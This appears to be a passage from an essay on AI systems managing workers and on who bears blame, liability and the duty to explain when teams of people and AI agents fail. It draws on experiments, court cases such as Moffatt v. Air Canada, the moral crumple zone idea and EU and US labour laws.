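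The evidence on evaluation by AI is more mixed. *The Janus Face of Artificial Intelligence Feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment in which employees received performance feedback from an AI or a human manager. The AI's feedback improved performance, but telling employees that it came from an AI reduced their performance, though less so among those who had been with the firm longer. An employer interested only in output would have a reason to hide the AI, as Luna did when hiring. That would harm employees, who can't properly question a judgement if they don't know that software made it.

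### Workers' needs and health

How an AI manager affects workers depends partly on what authority they keep. In the interviews by Lee and colleagues, AI was an assistant to the doctors, an arbiter of loans for the finance workers and something close to a manager for the others. A doctor who can reject a diagnosis mainly needs to see the evidence for it. A banker who can't reject a loan decision needs reasons that make sense to the customer, or a way to reopen the case. When software sets a worker's shifts, she needs someone who can change them when her child is ill.

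Better explanations would therefore help the doctor more than the shift worker. An agent could explain the shift worker's rota perfectly and still leave her with nobody to negotiate with. Luna handled negotiation well, at least according to the clerk who praised its flexibility about time off.

The evidence on physical health comes mostly from warehouses, where software has measured people's pace for years. In *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), staff of a US Senate committee led by Bernie Sanders reported that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. They also described an internal Amazon study, Project Soteria, that linked the speed of work to injuries. Amazon disputes the report and says it later found the study's analysis unsound.

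Comparing companies can't separate the effect of the software from that of the targets, the robots or the goods people lift. A human supervisor with a stopwatch could set the same dangerous pace, but software makes it easier to enforce that pace on everyone for every minute of a shift, and harder for workers to slow down unnoticed. An AI manager that can hold a conversation might lower a worker's target when she mentions a sore wrist, or it might persuade her to finish the shift. Its response probably depends on whether the employer scores it on injuries as well as speed.

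The largest gap in the evidence is workers' health. None of the experiments above tracked it, and most were too short for it to change. A 17% gain in picking efficiency over 15 days is impressive, but strained backs and burnout can take much longer to appear, and their costs often fall on the worker or a later employer.

### A trial that would settle more of the dispute

A chain of small shops or cafés could run a better test. It would randomly give half its branches an AI manager for shifts, tasks and feedback, and keep human managers for those duties in the other half. Within each half, it would vary whether a person or a screen delivered the decisions. Employees would know from the start that any decision could have been made by a person or an AI. The chain could then tell whether people objected to the AI's decisions or to hearing them from a machine. Only humans would be able to dismiss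 staff throughout, because nobody should lose a job through a mistake in a trial.

The trial would need many branches, because people who work together tend to be happy or unhappy together. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in welfare, with the usual 5% threshold and an 80% chance of finding it, the chain would need

2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.2² = 392 workers

under each kind of manager if they were all independent. Suppose each branch has ten employees and 5% of the variation in their welfare comes from the branch. The required number then rises by a factor of

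1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45,

to about 570 workers, or 57 branches under each kind of manager. The same 114 branches could also show whether the messenger matters. To find out whether the effect of the AI's decisions depends on who delivers them, the chain would need about four times as many.

To measure compliance, researchers should count how often workers follow proper instructions and how often they refuse improper ones. They could plant a few harmless tests, such as an order to sign for a delivery before counting it, and explain them to the workers afterwards. Measures of performance should include waste and complaints as well as sales. For welfare, researchers should record injuries, sick days, sleep, pay and last-minute shift changes, and ask workers how they feel about the job.

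Studies of AI managers also need to follow the people who leave. In a hypothetical branch with an AI manager, four of the ten workers dislike it, would rate their welfare at 2 out of 10, and quit. The other six stay and rate theirs at 8. In a second branch, ten people under a human manager all stay and rate theirs at 7. A survey of current staff would show an average of 8 under the AI and 7 under the person, but the average for everyone who started is 5.6 under the AI and 7 under the person.

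The trial should last at least a year, so that the novelty fades and injuries that develop slowly have time to appear. The chain should keep the same model throughout, or switch every AI-run branch to a new model on the same day and analyse the periods before and after the switch separately. It would also have to give AI and human managers the same budget and targets. Otherwise one manager could look better than another just because it had an easier target.

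If AI-run branches performed better and did no worse on welfare, opponents would have to argue from the principle that nobody should answer to a machine. If the branches sold more but more people were injured in them, supporters would have to say how much extra output justifies an injury, and why the injured person should accept that. If workers did worse only when a screen delivered the decisions, a chain could keep the AI's rota and pay a person to discuss it with them, as long as that person was allowed to change it.

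## Who answers when a team of people and AI agents fails

A person who has the power to change a rota set by an AI manager should have to answer for a bad one she leaves in place. It is harder to say who should answer when an agent does something nobody chose or foresaw. The blame, the duty to explain and the financial loss can also fall on different parties. If an agent pays a fraudster, for example, colleagues may blame the clerk, the finance manager may have to explain the payment to the auditors, and the firm loses the money.

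### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. He started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. The maker of an ordinary product passes control to the user through operating instructions that describe what the product will do. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible because everyone knows how candles behave, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

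A machine that keeps learning in use doesn't fit this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower adapt to the traffic, and one of them leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour and missing a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own settings since installation, and nobody in the building chose those settings. The lift learns by trial and error, so some mistakes are unavoidable. Matthias thought that society couldn't do without these machines and would face more and more cases in which blaming anyone was unjust.

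Language-model agents mostly don't learn in this way, since the model's internal settings usually stay fixed while the agent works. But an agent's behaviour depends on the emails it reads, the notes it keeps and the replies it gets, and neither the developer nor the firm can know these in advance. Matthias's point about supervision also applies to these agents. A human expert could check every diagnosis made by a machine that detects cancer, but that would remove the reason for using the machine.

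One reply is that an earlier choice can make someone responsible for a failure they couldn't control at the time. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but she is responsible for the crash because she chose to drink knowing she would drive. A firm similarly chooses to use an agent, usually knowing that it will sometimes go wrong. If 2% of the agent's letters contain a serious mistake and the firm lets it send 1,000 a month, the firm has accepted about 20 bad letters a month without knowing which ones they will be. Matthias rejects this use of statistics because an error rate can't guarantee that a particular error won't happen. But people can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing when the harm will come.

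This reply works less well when the earlier choice was sensible. The law firm Wilk Auslander warns in *Nine Seconds* that a disaster like the PocketOS deletion begins "with a decision that seemed entirely reasonable at the time". If a company tested its agent thoroughly and set tight limits, but the agent still made a kind of mistake nobody had seen before, perhaps nobody deserves blame. The injured person can still be compensated, though. Matthias notes that society already shares the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. The gap therefore seems much narrower for compensation than for blame.

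### The moral crumple zone

People may also fill the gap by blaming whoever was nearest. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An operator who serves as a moral crumple zone takes the blame for what the system did, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the technology's reputation.

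One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, which stalled the plane. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The controls also didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing.

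News reports focused on the pilots' failure to understand the situation. Some reports mentioned only further down that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. Elish also criticises how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, only the pilot can have failed when the handover goes wrong. A supplier of AI agents could get similar protection from a contract that requires a person to approve every action, whether or not anyone has time to.

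By May 2026, the pilots had carried much of the public blame for the crash for almost 17 years. That month, a Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). It fined each company €225,000, the maximum. Prosecutors had appealed after a lower court acquitted both companies in 2023. Airbus and Air France said they would appeal against the conviction.

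In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. Investigators later found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that Uber's system disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. The driver had been looking down, and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly at fault, as is common in these cases. But when people treat such a mistake as the whole explanation, the person who made it can become a crumple zone, taking the blame for the system's failures as well.

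When the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave cancer patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, however, the public blamed the software. Its display had indicated to the technicians that it hadn't delivered a dose. The accidents also became public only after months of inquiries, and Elish expects crumple zones to form mainly just after a well-publicised accident. A firm should therefore be slow to name a culprit after such an accident.

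The clerk who has to approve 300 recommendations a day could easily become a moral crumple zone, because her job already breaks the matching rule from research on automated cars. If a recommendation turns out badly, the record will show that she approved it.

### Meaningful human control as a test

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions a system must meet for people to be properly in control of it. They developed the conditions for autonomous weapons but meant them to apply more widely, for example to self-driving cars.

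The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts those reasons depend on. For example, a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies did well until someone noticed that it was detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves. An invoice agent might likewise learn to pay bills with a familiar layout. It would look reliable until a fraudster copied the layout, because it had never tracked the manager's reason for paying, which is that the goods arrived.

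The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Suppose the agent's developers know that it handles disputes badly but assume that the customer will check its work. The finance manager knows that she will have to answer for the agent but thinks it handles disputes well. No one has both kinds of understanding, so there is a responsibility gap even though the developers and the manager are competent and meant no harm.

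The test for meaningful human control doesn't require a person to approve each action. An agent that works overnight can pass if the manager understood its limits when she set its permissions. A system with a person at the controls fails if she doesn't understand it. This makes the test a better guide than counting approvals, and a firm can apply it before anything goes wrong. It is less useful for dividing up blame afterwards, because it doesn't settle whose reasons the system should track or how reliably. A system can also pass while doing harm that its owner intended, such as cheating suppliers exactly as the manager wants.

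### Experiments on handing over a moral decision

Tracing depends partly on whether people who use an agent still see the outcome as theirs. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, tested this in two online experiments with 5,639 participants in total. Each participant faced a choice between a default $5 donation, which would buy a mosquito net for one child, and a $7 donation, which would give vitamin A to seven children. Before choosing, some participants could hand the decision to an AI, and others could hand it to another participant. Those who handed it over would never learn which donation was made.

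The first experiment had 800 participants, mostly students. When the alternative was an AI, 17% handed over the decision, compared with 6.75% when it was a person. The second used larger and more representative samples from Germany and the United States, and the figures were 27.8% for an AI and 18.3% for a person. This is surprising, because people in earlier studies mostly said they didn't want machines to make moral decisions.

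In the second experiment, the researchers also varied whether the decision was real. For participants with a real decision, they paid out one donation in ten.

| Share who handed over the decision | Real donation | Hypothetical donation |
|---|---|---|
| To an AI | 29.7% | 25.9% |
| To another person | 15.9% | 20.7% |

Real consequences made people more willing to delegate to an AI and less willing to delegate to a person. Hüholt and Szech think the AI was a more comfortable way to avoid responsibility, because people could persuade themselves that it would choose better. Participants who could delegate to an AI rated AI's moral ability at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate only to a person rated it at 2.47 in both cases.

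This suggests that some people adjusted their opinion of the AI to suit themselves, but the shift was small, and the average rating stayed below the middle of the scale. People who delegated also felt less responsible, by 0.76 points on a five-point scale, and by a further 0.24 when the delegate was an AI. Delegating may not have caused this difference, since people who don't want responsibility may be more likely to delegate.

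In the first experiment, 44% of those who chose the AI said they did so because it would make a better decision, and only 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of those who chose a human delegate, 4% said they expected a better decision and 44% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Participants knew nothing about how the AI worked. It was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves, so there was little reason to expect it to do better than they would. The stated reasons could reflect self-deception or an honest but mistaken belief that AI is good at such decisions.

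None of the participants had a boss or could lose a job over the result, and most of them made the decision themselves. A finance manager has more reason to keep control than they did. But if she also tends to think more highly of her agent when a decision is difficult, her oversight will be weakest in the cases that most need it. That would widen the gap between who feels responsible for an agent's mistake and who can face consequences for it.

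### Agency law and the agent that nobody can sue

An AI agent is not a legal person. It can't own money, employ anyone or be a defendant, so liability has to fall on people and firms. The title of the OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* is legally wrong, because Andon Labs was the worker's employer.

Agency law determines when one person's acts bind another. If a firm authorises a clerk to order cartons, her orders bind the firm. Even orders above her spending limit can bind it, if the firm has led the supplier to believe she has the authority to place them. Employers also generally have to pay for harm their employees do in the course of their work. Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* (2026) argues that the law should likewise treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them.

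Traditional agency law doesn't quite fit, because it governs relations between persons. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. For an outsider, the result is often the same, since a firm is also responsible for its instruments. But a human agent owes the firm loyalty and care, and the firm can sue one who breaks those duties. An AI agent has no such duties and no assets, so the firm can recover money only from the agent's supplier. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) examines how agency law could guide developers who want agents to act in line with people's values.

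The best-known decided case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, a chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that he could book a flight and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Staff later told him that the airline didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal said this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity" and called the argument remarkable.

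Moffatt won because the airline owed him a duty of care, the chatbot's statement was misleading and negligent, and he lost money by relying on it. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal found Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages. The tribunal didn't base its decision on agency law, and a small-claims tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. Under the same reasoning, a firm that took reasonable care could still argue that it wasn't negligent.

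Later developments make it harder to blame the AI. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a German case in which a chatbot falsely called two celebrity doctors specialists in aesthetic medicine or surgery. A higher court in Hamm held the doctors responsible and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, though it allowed an appeal. A 2025 California law, AB 316, went further and stopped defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". They can still dispute whether they caused the harm or could have foreseen it. DLA Piper thinks courts may in effect be moving towards strict liability for what firms' chatbots say, which would make a firm liable even if it had been careful.

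How users and suppliers should share responsibility is less settled. In August 2026, a US appeals court considered Perplexity's AI assistant, which shops on Amazon for its users. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and noted that there was almost no case law on who answers for AI agents. It concluded that the user, with the tool's help, was the one who accessed Amazon's computers. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, stresses how narrow the ruling is. The ruling concerns a law on computer access, so it doesn't decide who would pay if the assistant ordered the wrong goods.

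A case against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, suggests that suppliers may be liable. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* explains that the court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday was itself an "agent" of the employers who used its software. The agent in that theory is a company, which applicants can sue and which has money to pay them. A new EU product liability directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Software makers will have to compensate individuals for injuries and some other losses caused by defects, even if the makers weren't negligent. The directive doesn't cover a firm's purely financial losses, which are the kind an AI agent handling invoices is most likely to cause.

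### The law on AI that manages workers

Workers who disagree with an AI manager have more specific rights in Europe than in most of the United States. The table lists the main rules and failed proposals.

| Law | Main rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive | A person must take any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account | Due in national law by 2 December 2026 |
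| EU data protection regulation (GDPR) | Software alone may not take decisions that seriously affect someone, with some exceptions | Applies since 2018 |
| EU AI Act, ban on reading emotions | Employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons | Applies since February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk employment systems | Employers must put capable people in charge of AI that hires, evaluates or dismisses | EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
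| Illinois HB 3773 | Employers may not use AI in ways that discriminate, and must tell workers when they use it for employment decisions | Applies since January 2026 |
| California privacy rules | Workers get notice of important automated decisions and some rights to opt out | Employers must comply by January 2027 |
| California SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act" | Employers could not have relied on software alone to discipline or dismiss | The governor vetoed it in October 2025; its author introduced a successor, SB 947, in 2026 |

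The Platform Work Directive covers people who work through apps, such as drivers and couriers, so it wouldn't help an invoice clerk. It gives platform workers the right to a written explanation of serious decisions and to a human review, with a reply within two weeks. The staff who oversee the software must have the authority to overrule it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. Directives bind governments more directly than firms, so workers in a country that missed the deadline for putting this one into national law may have to wait for these rights.

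The data protection rule also covers the clerk, but courts have had to decide when software alone has made a decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. That year, an Amsterdam appeals court found that human involvement in Uber's removal of some drivers was little more than symbolic. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, both courts looked at real as well as formal authority. The UK has since relaxed its version of the rule so that employers can use automated decisions more freely, but workers can still contest the result and ask for a person to intervene.

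California's privacy rules come closest to defining a genuine human decision. The person must know how to interpret the software's output, must review it along with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. A manager who dismissed a worker after looking only at an AI's recommendation would not meet this standard.

### One failure in a chain

Suppose the firm's agents also chase unpaid bills. The finance manager tells the lead agent to reduce overdue accounts by the end of the month, but to go easy on regular customers. The lead agent tells a collections agent to stop deliveries to anyone more than 60 days late, without mentioning regular customers. A café that has bought from the firm for years paid on time but mistyped the invoice number. The collections agent finds no matching payment and cancels the café's Friday delivery, and the café loses £3,000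 over the weekend.

A clerk had approved the cancellation. It was one of 200 in her queue, and she had two hours, or 36 seconds for each.

| | What they could have done | Likely blame | What they pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Spotted the mistake in 36 seconds, in theory | High, because the log shows her approval | Probably nothing, but she may lose her job |
| Finance manager | Required a phone call before any cancellation | Some | Probably nothing |
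| The firm | Given the clerk enough time, or let fewer cancellations through | Low inside the firm, high from the café | The café's loss |
| Supplier of the agents | Made the agent look for payments of the same amount under other numbers | Low, unless someone investigates | A share, if the contract allows it |

The café has a contract with the firm and doesn't need to know which agent made the mistake. If the firm broke the contract by cancelling the delivery, it has to compensate the café, subject to the contract's terms. It can then try to recover the money from its supplier. If the supplier's contract caps claims at one year's fees, which are £1,200, the firm bears at least £1,800 of the loss.

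Tomašev and colleagues describe how liability works when different companies run the agents. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A has no contract with C. A therefore holds B liable for C's mistake, and B has to claim from C. Delegating a task doesn't free an agent from liability for it. But each claim depends on the underlying contract, and if B goes bankrupt, A may never get its money back.

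Whether the firm was careless is a separate question. A formula from the American judge Learned Hand treats a failure to take a precaution as negligent when

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose that a phone call to each customer takes ten minutes and costs £3.33 in wages, and that one cancellation in 40 is a mistake costing £3,000. The expected loss is then £75 per cancellation, so skipping the call is clearly negligent by this test. But the 200 calls would take more than 33 hours, and the clerk had two. The firm could easily have afforded a precaution that she had no time to take. Blaming her would make her a moral crumple zone, and it would also leave the firm with no reason to hire more help.

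### The proposed remedies

Bara's rule that every AI output needs a named human owner would give someone a reason to think about the café before the agent runs. In this chain, the owner should be the finance manager, because she can change the collections agent's instructions. Naming the clerk would not change the next batch, though it would be easier because her name is already in the log.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose "liability firebreaks", points in a chain where responsibility stops being passed along. At a firebreak, an agent must either take on full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. An agent has no money, so in practice the company that runs it, or an insurer, would have to accept the liability. This could work well, because a company that had to pay for each mistaken cancellation would expect to lose £75 per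 cancellation and would have a strong reason to make the £3.33 phone call. However, if agents stopped too often, the manager would receive too many requests, so firebreaks belong at steps that are hard to undo, such as cancelling a delivery.

A tamper-proof log of who delegated what to whom would show that the lead agent dropped the instruction about regular customers. Without it, the firm might have only the agent's own explanation. The AI Act will require employers to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. But a log can also help to create a crumple zone if it records the clerk's approval and not the length of her queue, because she will then look careless. It should therefore also record what she could see, how long she had and whether anyone had raised an objection.

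A right to human review helps most when someone can still reverse the decision, for example by restoring a driver's account. It can't give the café back the weekend it lost. The affected person also has to know that software was involved and have time to complain, so the firm should not treat a lack of appeals as evidence that the agent is doing well.

### Owners who are accountable in name only

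The strongest objection to all of these remedies is that each relies on a person who may be unable to do what it requires. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out that involving a person doesn't guarantee that they are effective, particularly when a system works far faster and at a far larger scale than they can. According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, such people often know too little, have too little time, and tend to accept what a system offers them. Tomašev and colleagues themselves warn against putting people into delegation chains merely to absorb liability.

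The objection limits who can be a named owner, but it doesn't defeat the idea. The owner should be able to stop the agent, change its limits and see other agents' objections without needing permission or losing a bonus for the delay. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will similarly require employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

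Time is the hardest of these to guarantee because the firm pays for it every week. If an owner can properly check only half of her agent's hard-to-undo decisions, the firm can double the hours she has for checking, give the agent fewer such decisions, or accept the risk and insure against it. If it does none of these, the director who set her workload should answer for the mistakes she had no time to catch.
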